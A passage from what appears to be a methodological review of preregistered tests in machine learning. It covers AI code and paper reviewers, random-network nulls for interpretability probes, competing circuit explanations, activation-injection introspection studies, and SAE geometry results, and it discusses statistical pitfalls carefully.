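For a positive verdict, contamination had to reduce the prediction error one second ahead by at least 10%, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. The error fell by 12.1%, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.0735 to 0.0011, so the registered verdict was negative. The plan also included a second type of network and two other time spans, for six combinations in total. Contamination reduced the error in all six, and only the main test's interval included zero. Leakage probably does make these networks look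 more accurate than they are, but the confirmatory test did not establish this.

### Three runs of the same file

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, asked whether AI code reviewers find more planted bugs when they take a second look. Each condition had 24 runs, three on each of eight files. Reviewers who looked twice found the planted bug in 22 runs, and those who looked once found it in 14. A test that treats the 24 runs as independent gives p = 0.017.

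However, the three runs on a file usually agreed. In 21 of 32 combinations of file and condition, all three found the bug or all three missed it. When each file counts as one observation, looking twice did better on five files and tied on three, so p = 2 × 0.5^5 = 0.0625. More runs on the same eight files would hardly help. Kwon estimates that a follow-up needs 12 to 25 files to have a good chance of detecting a moderate effect. Kwon reports both p-values because the correction came after the results.

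Reviewers in the two-look condition had already found the bug in 20 runs before their second look, although their prompts up to that point were identical to those in the one-look condition. The second look added only two of the eight extra successes, which weakened the claim further.

### How much reviewers miss

Those examples are all successes. Faults that reviewers miss leave no such record, but researchers can estimate how often this happens by planting errors as a positive control. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and asked two older open models to review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when a sentence in the prompt told them to verify the paper.

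A clean review means little when the reviewer would notice a serious error only 22% of the time. If a paper has a 50% chance of containing one such error, and the reviewer never raises false alarms, a clean report lowers that chance only to 44%. With a reviewer who would notice the error 90% of the time, a clean report lowers it to 9%.

Dong tested newer models on short programs that had passed their visible tests. Hidden tests showed that 110 of these programs were defective. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of them in one reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight readings. If every defect had the same independent chance of detection each time, eight readings would have found about 60%. Some defects must be much harder for this model to detect than others, so repeated readings bring diminishing returns.

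More readings also produce more false alarms. After eight readings, the model had flagged 16.0% of the programs that passed the hidden tests. Passing programs outnumbered defective ones by about eight to one, so fewer than one in five flagged programs would be defective. Flaws in the benchmark partly explain the low detection rate. Two AI raters examined 57 defects that three model families had missed, and agreed that in 44 of them the instructions did not make clear what the program should do.

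Dong also had the research itself reviewed. Claude, an AI agent, designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reviewed each report with access to the raw records, recomputing the results and checking every sentence. Eight reports passed after 3 to 11 rounds, and the report behind the main results took 21. For every report, the reviewer still found substantive problems in the second-to-last round.

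The number of rounds shows that a report could still have substantive faults after one or two rounds of fixes. It does not show how much a single pass misses, because repairs to earlier problems caused some of the later ones. The reviewer was good at recomputation. For instance, it discovered that a program had misread one model's data, which meant recalculating every comparison between model families. Dong found it much less reliable at interpreting the numbers.

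The reviewer and every automatic check missed the worst known error. One study compared how an AI auditor read the same code alongside different versions of the instructions. In 384 readings, the auditor saw the wrong programs. The checks correctly confirmed that the code was identical in every condition, but every condition used the same wrong program. Claude noticed the mistake only when a program on a rating sheet returned the correct answer where it was supposed to return a wrong one.

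Reviewers' questions can also lead to false alarms. After an adversarial reviewer asked whether a second look might cause some earlier claims to disappear, Kwon searched two output files and reported that 113 claims had vanished without a record. Kwon retracted this the same day because a third file showed that the runs had failed before anyone reviewed those claims. In *The Fly That Stopped*, a study of an automated security tester, Moutesidis (2026) kept separate logs of the AI reviewer's and the AI builder's errors.

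### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may miss a fault for the same reason that the AI author made it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, largely on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random errors on four-option questions would match only a third of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models, so a better reviewer is not necessarily more independent.

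Using a reviewer from another company is an obvious response, and it worked for Otterson, but that is a single case without a controlled comparison. Dong's evidence is hard to interpret. In eight readings, a model from the same company as the program writer raised objections serious enough to block the program for only 4 of the 110 defective programs, compared with 33 for the outside model. Counting every objection reverses the order, to 59% for the same-company model and 35% for the outside model. The two models also ran with different sampling settings.

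Adding a different kind of check to an AI auditor may catch more faults than adding a different model. Dong planted faults in 140 small scientific data tables. A conventional program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of them and an AI auditor flagged 65, but together they flagged 112. The auditor flagged columns whose values were physically implausible for their units. It missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which the program caught easily, and all 20 in which some outcomes had been shuffled between rows.

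Reviewers can also pick up the author's view from the prompt. Every review prompt in Dong's project stated the claimed result first. Dong tried to test whether this mattered by taking a report that had been approved after six rounds and sending it to a reviewer with the result left out of the prompt. The reviewer found six new problems. But the prompt listed files that contained the result, so the blinding failed. There was also no ordinary seventh round for comparison, so the cause of the new findings is unknown.

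### Unwelcome results and when to stop

People tend to examine evidence against their views more critically than evidence for them. Researchers may therefore search for bugs when a result disappoints them but publish a pleasing result without the same scrutiny. Suppose there is no real effect, and a team looks for faults only when its test is not significant. If it makes up to three defensible repairs, and each repaired test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the overall chance can rise from 5% to 18.5%, even if every repair is correct.

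Otterson's review avoided this bias by attacking a result that agreed with the hypothesis. Frias committed the review's scoring rules before seeing its outcome and aimed the review at the study's main claims. Frias acknowledges that this left other findings unexamined, including the observation that four software packages had no tests for reversed meanings. Review can also make authors too critical of their own work. In Dong's last 13 rounds, most refusals concerned statements that were unfair to the project's work, such as a withdrawal that went further than the evidence required.

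The simplest safeguard is to list the checks in the plan and run all of them whatever the result. The plan should also include a stopping rule for review, because stopping as soon as the result looks right is another form of p-hacking. The rule could be a fixed number of rounds, or two consecutive reports that find no problems, from reviewers who have not seen each other's work.

Two separate reviews also make it possible to estimate roughly how many faults remain undiscovered. If one reviewer finds 10 faults, another finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the second reviewer has found 40% of the faults the first one found. If the second reviewer finds 40% of all faults, there are 8/0.4 = 20 in total. Together the two have found 14, which leaves about six. This calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both reviewers tend to miss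 the same kinds of faults, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low, so it is best to treat six as a minimum.

### Why a repair needs new data

A repair is new, unreviewed code, so it can introduce faults of its own. Li and colleagues replaced a scoring program that had ignored their changes to the questions, but the new program requested probabilities for only the most likely next tokens. If none of the permitted answers was among them, each answer got a score of minus infinity, and the measured effect of changing the question became exactly zero. The team noticed this only by reading individual outputs, and then declared the whole study exploratory.

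Withdrawing a claim, as Frias did, needs no new data, and neither does a correction already specified in the frozen plan, like Singh's. Most other repairs involve a choice by someone who has seen the results, so a claim that depends on such a repair needs to be tested on new data.

In a preregistered pilot, Moutesidis tested whether a new scheduler makes an automated security tester repeat itself less. The pilot compared the new scheduler with the standard one on four targets, with three seeds each. The tester repeated itself less with the new scheduler in all nine pairs that differed, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.5^9, or about 0.002. But on three of the four targets, the seeds produced identical repetition rates. Counting each target once gives three improvements and a tie, with p = 0.5^3 = 0.125.

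Moutesidis made the target the unit of analysis and started again with nine new targets. Seven were ties, and the plan required at least five targets to differ, so the result was inconclusive. The ties all occurred on targets where the tester ran out of things to do before using its 60 steps. A third study used ten new targets on which the tester had used every step in an earlier screening run. Two were unusable, two were ties and six favoured the new scheduler, giving a p-value of 0.5^6, or 0.016. The confirmed claim is narrower than the one the pilot had suggested, because it covers only targets where the tester uses all its steps.

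## Why can a claim about network internals pass its tests and still be wrong?

Moutesidis's claim was about how an automated tester behaves, and anyone with the logs can check it by counting how often the tester repeats itself. A claim about a network's internals also requires an inference. Researchers measure something, such as a probe's accuracy or the effect of disabling a component, and infer that the network represents a concept or carries out a computation. That inference can be wrong even if the researchers fixed their plan in advance, ran it once on sealed data and made no programming mistakes.

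### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted what the photographs showed. The analysis tested each spot separately without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance.

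*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on the language model BERT, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then extracted the main directions of variation in each layer and correlated each direction with whether the review was positive. Several of the many correlations were significant at the 5% level, as expected from chance alone. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

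Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations, as it would have with the salmon. The probe is a harder case because its accuracy would hold up on any number of new reviews. Even with random weights, BERT gives each word its own pattern of numbers, and the average over a sentence still reflects which words were in it. A probe can therefore learn that sentences containing "awful" tend to be negative, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had computed the sentiment.

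The remedy is to compare the trained network with a computational null as well as with guessing. The researchers choose a score, such as probe accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. They then randomise the network B times and repeat the whole method on each random copy. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any B. A small B only limits how low p can go. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

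In the constructed example from earlier sections, a probe correctly classified 60% of 1,000 new sentences as true or false. Suppose the researchers train the same kind of probe on each of 100 random networks, and seven of these probes reach 60% or more. Then p = 8/101, or about 0.08. The original probe can still tell true sentences from false ones, but there is no good evidence that the network's training contributed to the probe's accuracy.

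*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing.

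The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings of the input words, and only the layers above them were random. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the last layer their advantage was about 25 standard deviations. The model seems to build some representation of space, but much of the information the probe uses was already in the embeddings.

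BERT may represent sentiment even if it fails to beat random networks, because a test with 1,000 sentences could miss a modest advantage, and the advantage did grow in the later layers. A pass can also be mistaken. The paper's claim that no dead salmon can survive a null that randomises every weight is too strong, since a test at the 5% level may let through one random network in 20. Testing every layer raises the chance of a false positive. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. A simpler solution is to compare BERT's best layer with the best layer of each random network, which accounts for the search across layers.

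The plan must also name the null, because different nulls test different things. A fully random network shows what the architecture and input produce without training. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the other weights isolates what the layers add, and a partly trained network shows whether the finding depends on the later stages of training. Most of these comparisons need no retraining.

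### Four failure modes

The same paper separates four problems that researchers often lump together as "fragility". The random BERT combines the first and the last.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | What preregistration does about it | What the plan must add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation error | The finding depends on the seed, the sample or the settings, or is the luckiest of many | Fixes the number of tests and the correction | Enough data and several seeds |
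| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly | Nothing, unless the plan sets a minimum fit | A minimum fit, and a verdict for when nothing reaches it |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Nothing | Named rivals, and an intervention for which they predict different results |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The measured quantity is not what the claim is about | Puts both in writing, so that readers can compare them | A control that has the measured quantity without the claimed mechanism |

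Preregistration was designed to prevent researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, and it does this well. It helps a little when a test doesn't measure what the claim is about, but a team can still preregister a probe's accuracy as a test of what a network computes. Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to that computation. In Modgil's fluid networks, some directions were easy to read, but changing them had almost no effect on the output.

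Non-identifiability is the least familiar of the four, and the paper illustrates it with a small network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. To test a proposed circuit, researchers commonly disable everything outside it, here by setting it to 0, and check whether the output stays the same. It does for both inputs, whether the proposed circuit is A alone, B alone, or A and B together. A preregistered test of the claim "A carries out this behaviour" would therefore succeed on every new dataset.

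Preferring the smallest circuit can't decide between A alone and B alone, because they are the same size, but a different intervention rules out both. If the researchers force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation based on B alone predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both parts.

In a network this small, it is obvious which intervention to try. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. Large networks also contain backup pathways, so disabling a component that matters may change nothing. If the evidence fits several explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

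### Two accounts of one network

Something similar happened with a small but real network. Five objects can be ordered in 120 ways, and applying one reordering (a permutation) after another gives a third. Researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer to name the third permutation when given the first two. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, and mathematicians understand the task thoroughly.

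In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained these networks using representation theory, which describes each permutation by a matrix. Multiplying two matrices corresponds to applying one permutation after the other. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and finds the answer whose matrix matches the product. They examined the weights and outputs, and confirmed the account by disabling parts of the network.

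In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets, such as all the permutations that put a given object in a given position. Each neuron adds a number from the first input to a number from the second, and the two cancel when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's class. The 25 classes of this kind are together enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

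Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions on 128 networks. If it is correct, reversing the sign of both numbers should do no harm, because they would still cancel, but reversing only one should sharply reduce accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 100% in the first case and fell to 0% in the second. They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted theirs equally well. For example, the network's outputs correlate with a quantity computed from the matrices, but counting the classes that two permutations share gives the same correlation. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

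Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then applied the same argument to the second account, the coset account. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, they repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew this account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supported it only weakly.

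Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. The matrices in these networks shuffle a small, fixed set of points. In the main example, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. All the permutations that send a given point to the same place form a coset, which is why one team saw matrices and the other saw classes. The new account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The common kind needs at least 5 points and 25 neurons for a complete circuit, while the rare kind needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

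To check their account, the researchers turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy without trying every question. If the account describes the network well, the program can take shortcuts and still give a high guarantee. On 100 networks, it took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every question, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. For about half the networks, it guaranteed nothing. The researchers then found specific departures from their account in many of these networks. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

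A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, because a cruder translation of the explanation into a program would also give a low figure. But all 100 networks had the features that the first two teams described, and the fuller account fits only about half of the networks, so those features do not determine which algorithm a network uses.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with this episode. The first two papers had both passed peer review and looked credible, so anyone who had to rely on one of them had no way to choose. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published work at any time, and would gradually turn what they learn into audit guidelines. Early examples include running every method on a null and repeating patching with several sets of prompts.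 They do not want the guidelines to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct. A large survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes its own evaluation framework.

### The same behaviour, analysed thousands of ways

Two teams explained the permutation networks differently because they looked at different things. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much explanations vary when the tool and the model are the same. The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the behaviour to be explained was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

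Software for finding circuits makes the analyst choose many settings. Mahale varied seven of them, taking every option from a published implementation:

- the quantity that guides the search for important connections;
- how to disable the connections outside the circuit;
- how to build the altered prompts used for comparison;
- how to score a circuit;
- how strict a threshold to apply;
- which of two prompt formats to use;
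- which random seed selects the prompts.

The plan, which Mahale committed and tagged before the main run, covered 18,480 combinations. One search method crashed every time, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so the analysis uses the other 7,561.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. The statement said whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The registered threshold for calling the statements unstable was 20%. With nine possible statements, the highest possible rate is 88.9%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses,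 and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

Agreeing on one setting would not solve the problem. Of the seven settings, the scoring rule mattered most, and fixing it still left the rate at 59.4%. Fixing the seed lowered the rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so the disagreement comes far more from the analysts' choices than from the prompts they draw. Circuit size, which is a result rather than a setting, mattered more than any of the seven. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the rate was 27.1% (interval 25.5% to 28.6%).

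Circuit size also distorted a comparison with random circuits. The plan predicted that the discovered circuits would be indistinguishable from random ones, but the random circuits gave more consistent statements (a rate of 67.7%). This happened because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model and can produce only one statement. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits were more consistent, at 27.5% against 42.3%. Mahale reports both comparisons, but a reader who saw only the registered one would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

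One objection is that different circuits may be different descriptions of a single mechanism, as in cases Bayat Makou and colleagues reported in 2026. Mahale replies that the circuits don't get the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but two unrelated circuits of the same accuracy would agree almost as often by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

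This reply is weaker than it looks. A third of the analyses yielded circuits of ten connections out of 32,491, and accuracy at the low end was about 51%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Circuits that barely perform the task will give different answers on individual examples and place the task in different parts of the network. That is misspecification, and a minimum accuracy in the plan would have excluded these circuits. But tiny circuits don't fully explain the disagreement, because the statements still differed in 51% of pairs at 1,000 connections and 57% at 2,000.

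The study covers one model and one task, and just over half of the surviving analyses used the same scoring rule. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m. Even so, the result shows a gap in ordinary preregistration. An analyst who registers one path can no longer pick the most convenient circuit, but a second analyst can register another path in equally good faith and report an incompatible result. To address this, a plan has to include a range of defensible paths and specify how much they must agree. Mahale suggests requiring at least 80% of them to produce the same statement.

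### "Validation is not identification"

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers about network internals usually answer a different question from the one they raise. An intervention shows what changed, but whether the change reveals a particular mechanism depends on further assumptions. Economists call these identification assumptions and are expected to state them whenever they claim that one thing causes another. Papers on networks often report a good score on some measure of fit instead.

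Later work has found that some of these unstated assumptions are false. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that patching a direction in a network's activations can change the output as expected even when the behaviour does not normally depend on that direction. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. This makes it hard to argue that either set of features corresponds to the network's real units.

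The first three columns below follow Lin and Liu's own summary. The last adds a check that a plan could register.

| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption it leaves untested | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patching | The output changes | The patch did not work through a dormant or parallel pathway | Patch rival directions and components of the same size |
| Steering with SAE features | Behaviour changes when a feature is active | The features are the network's own basic units | Repeat with dictionaries of other sizes and seeds |
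| Matching a network to a simple causal model | A high alignment score | The search found a real match, not an accidental one | Run the same search on a random network |
| Probing, then removing the information | Behaviour changes, or does not | The removal was complete and the information was in one place | Train a new probe after the removal |

Lin and Liu also audited ten well-known published papers. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted the claim, and eight relied fully or partly on a measure of fit where an assumption was needed. In a second audit, of 30 papers, none had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 made the same substitution, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements.

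The audits are much weaker evidence than the argument. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them. Two people classified the 30, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract is unlikely to reveal a section in the body of the paper, so finding no such section in the 30 adds almost nothing to finding none in the ten. The two raters also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would also produce low agreement. They acknowledge most of these limits and do not offer the counts as estimates for the whole field.

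In the two-part network above, a perfect score is compatible with three different circuits, so the argument does not depend on the counts. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, number the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it were false. They admit that sections listing assumptions could become boilerplate. That risk is probably smaller if the list appears in a preregistration, where each assumption can be paired with a test and a consequence for the verdict.

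### Can a model tell that someone has changed its activations?

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment in which models seemed to notice changes to their own internal states. Lindsey told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind. On some trials, the researcher steered the model towards a concept, such as bread. The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Claude models sometimes answered correctly and rarely reported an injection when there was none.

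Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, noticed that "someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials of this experiment, so running more trials could not separate the two explanations. They added a third condition that left the activations unchanged but included a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original version, but they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

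The version with three answers is the fairer test, because a model with no better option might reasonably classify a planted sentence as an injected thought. The models' failure in that version could still come partly from misunderstanding the question. Singh and colleagues claim only that success in the original test is not evidence that models can monitor themselves, not that models are unable to do so.

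They found a more basic problem in a related experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple probe given only the input embeddings predicted some of these labels as well as the models did, so predicting those labels did not require access to anything internal.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the injection test on two much larger open models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent answers, but it named the right concept no more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Correct answers became much rarer when the steering stopped before the model began its reply. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model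 detects that something has happened but not what it was, and that it names the right concept mainly because steering makes it more likely to talk about that concept.

Lederman and Mahowald's control questions complicated even the first half of this conclusion. At many layers, a model with an injected thought was just as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had itself. They had interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of the paper and later judged that analysis incomplete. At one of the better layers, the model also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either of these, so some effect remains. But the researchers focused on layers where the question about another model rarely got a "yes", and they picked those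 layers using the results, so the finding is exploratory.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence on the other side in *Latent Introspection*. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, and removed the steering before asking about it, so the model could not be reacting to a continuing disturbance or to its own odd replies. With a plain prompt, steering raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document on how a model might introspect, steering raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

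The model could also pick the concept from a list of nine better than chance. Its choices carried 1.05 bits of information out of a possible 3.17 with that prompt, and 1.66 bits with the best of the 24 prompts tried. This seems to contradict the idea that models detect only that something has happened. But Lederman and Mahowald object that steering towards a concept may make the model more likely to choose it from a list, whether or not it recognises the injection.

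Other results from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues fit a less specific explanation. Detection was about as good when the prompt wrongly said the researchers had retrained the model's weights, so the model apparently could not tell what kind of change it had undergone. The injection hardly affected answers to easy factual questions, but it moved answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. In several conditions, it moved those answers more than it moved answers about the injection itself. The document that helped this model lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use "introspection" for accurate reports that depend causally on internal states, and do not claim that the model represents its own states as such. On that narrower definition, they and Singh's team disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

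If Lindsey's design had been preregistered word for word, these open models would still have passed, because the design itself omitted the rival explanation. A confirmatory version would fix the layer, the steering strength and the prompt from earlier data, use new concepts, and include both the prompt manipulation and the question about another model. The plan would also state what each explanation predicts. A model that detects only irregularity should confuse prompt manipulation with activation steering, while one that detects changes to its activations should tell them apart. Even if a model clearly told them apart, Singh and colleagues point out that it could be detecting injections without any self-monitoring, by following a simple rule that reports tampering whenever the activations are unusually large. Ruling that out would require evidence about the mechanism that produces the report.

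## What have preregistered tests of network internals found?

In 2026 several researchers registered claims about the internals of neural networks before testing them, and most of their main predictions failed. Of Modgil's three studies of simulated fluids, one ended in "not supported" and two in "partially supported", and the six studies below did little better. Most of the researchers then looked for the reason. Because they had fixed their tests in advance, readers can tell this later work apart from the tests.

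### Predictions that came out reversed

Richards expected the geometry of a language model's activations to show where meaning concentrates. The study measured holonomy, a quantity from the mathematics of curved surfaces. Suppose someone carries an arrow around a closed path without ever turning it. On a flat floor, the arrow ends up pointing the way it started, but on a globe it can come back rotated. If the path runs from the equator to the north pole, down a meridian 90 degrees away and back along the equator, the arrow rotates by 90 degrees. This rotation is the holonomy, and dividing it by the area inside the path measures how curved the surface is there.

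Richards traced tiny loops around activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Richards used the effect on the next layer to compute holonomy, which is how far a frame (a pair of reference directions) has rotated by the end of a loop. Each loop lies in a plane defined by two directions. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis had already measured holonomy in image networks, using planes with no particular link to meaning. Richards instead built planes from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. An active plane used the strongest suitable pair of active features at that point in the text. A mixed plane, the control, used one active feature and one inactive feature picked at random.

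The prediction came from theory, so there was no exploratory effect to confirm. Richards used pilot texts only to estimate how much the measurements varied, which determines how many texts the study needs. After freezing the plan, Richards noticed that the estimate came from a different point in the network from the one the SAE describes. Richards estimated the variation again at the right point using reserved texts, recalculated the sample size and froze the plan again before using any of the main sample of 390 texts.

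Comparing the planes directly would have been unfair because activations have longer projections onto active planes than onto mixed ones. If holonomy depends on projection length, the two kinds of plane will differ for reasons unrelated to meaning. Before drawing each loop, Richards therefore rescaled the activation's projection onto the plane to one of two standard lengths and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

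The design also included planes through two random directions, and Richards predicted that holonomy would rise from random to mixed to active planes. But the shadows on random planes were so short that the ranges for the three kinds of plane barely overlapped, and matching them would have required extrapolation. Following the plan's rule for this case, Richards recorded the ordering as "undefined" and kept only the comparison between active and mixed planes. With three kinds of plane and two lengths for each text, the study has 2,340 measurements.

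Richards's main prediction required active planes to have at least 25% more holonomy than mixed ones, but they had about 25% less. On the log scale used in the analysis, the difference was −0.294 (interval −0.440 to −0.149) against a threshold of +0.223, and the verdict was "falsified". A separate prediction, that longer shadows would raise holonomy, also failed.

The paper's title calls this "a preregistered reversal", which slightly overstates the result, because Richards registered a test only for an increase. Active planes clearly had less holonomy in this experiment, but the interval includes values on both sides of −0.223, a 20% reduction, which is the same threshold in the other direction. Under an equivalent rule for decreases, the size of the reduction would have been inconclusive.

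The experiment's design cannot show why active and mixed planes differed. Active planes contain two active features and mixed planes only one, and Richards chose the active pair for its strength. Either fact could contribute to the difference, regardless of what the features mean. Adjusting the shadows also moved the loops to points that the model's activations may never reach. The loops' centres were typically 10.6 loop radii from the real activation for active planes and 13.9 for mixed ones, although this distance explained less than 1% of the variation in the gap between the two.

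A check made after the freeze raised a more serious doubt, which is that the instrument may be picking up something other than rotation. The procedure that carries the frame around a loop also stretches and shears it, and differences in this distortion explained about 40% of the variation in the gap. Richards proposes a new experiment, with planes matched on strength, number of active features, displacement and distortion, rather than a new theory in which meaning flattens the space around it.

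In another test of SAE features, family size had the opposite effect to the one predicted. An SAE sometimes gives a family of related concepts, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", one shared "fruit" feature and no features of their own, which researchers call feature absorption. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives when this should happen. Suppose k members of a family are active at once, each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, and every active feature adds a penalty λ. Separate features reproduce the activations exactly, with a total penalty of λk. One shared feature reduces the penalty to λ but leaves an error of α²k. Sharing therefore gives a lower total loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). This threshold is 2α² for two active members and about 1.33α² for four.

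Families with a low threshold should be absorbed more readily. To test this, the team ran the members of 50 word families one at a time through Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They recorded the most active SAE feature for each word, then calculated the share of words in each family that had the family's most common top feature. They registered that a correlation of −0.6 or lower between this share and the threshold would count as a pass, and anything above −0.3 as a falsification. The correlation was +0.41 (interval 0.13 to 0.62).

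Most of the positive correlation came from how the two quantities were calculated. Even if every word in a family has a different top feature, the most common top feature accounts for at least a quarter of the words in a family of four and a tenth in a family of ten. The team had also replaced k with family size in the formula, which raises the threshold for small families. The share and the threshold therefore both rise as families get smaller, so they correlate positively even without absorption. Subtracting the minimum share reduced the correlations to nearly zero.

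That correction removes the apparent evidence against the theory but provides none for it. According to an appendix, the theory may also not carry over to real models, since another prediction, which doesn't involve family size, failed too.

Zhang and colleagues then developed a new measure, which compares how well the SAE's learned directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match its individual members. They tried it on one set of families, chose a different version for each of two layers, and froze the procedure before scoring new families. With family size controlled for, the correlations were −0.605 on 75 new families at the earlier layer and −0.914 on 41 at the later one, close to the −0.681 and −0.933 found in the first set. The paper gives no intervals for the new families, but with 75 of them, −0.605 is compatible with values from about −0.74 to −0.43. Families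 with randomly swapped members did not reproduce either correlation (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 random draws).

This is a sensible way to recover from a failed test, and the new families confirm the new measure, though they come from the same model and the same SAE. An untrained dictionary would be a useful further control, because the threshold and the measure both depend partly on the same activations. The abstract reports the new correlations but not the failure of the preregistered measure, which appears only in the body and an appendix. The same team also ran what the paper calls an "external replication" on a larger model, using the original measure, and it failed again (+0.49).

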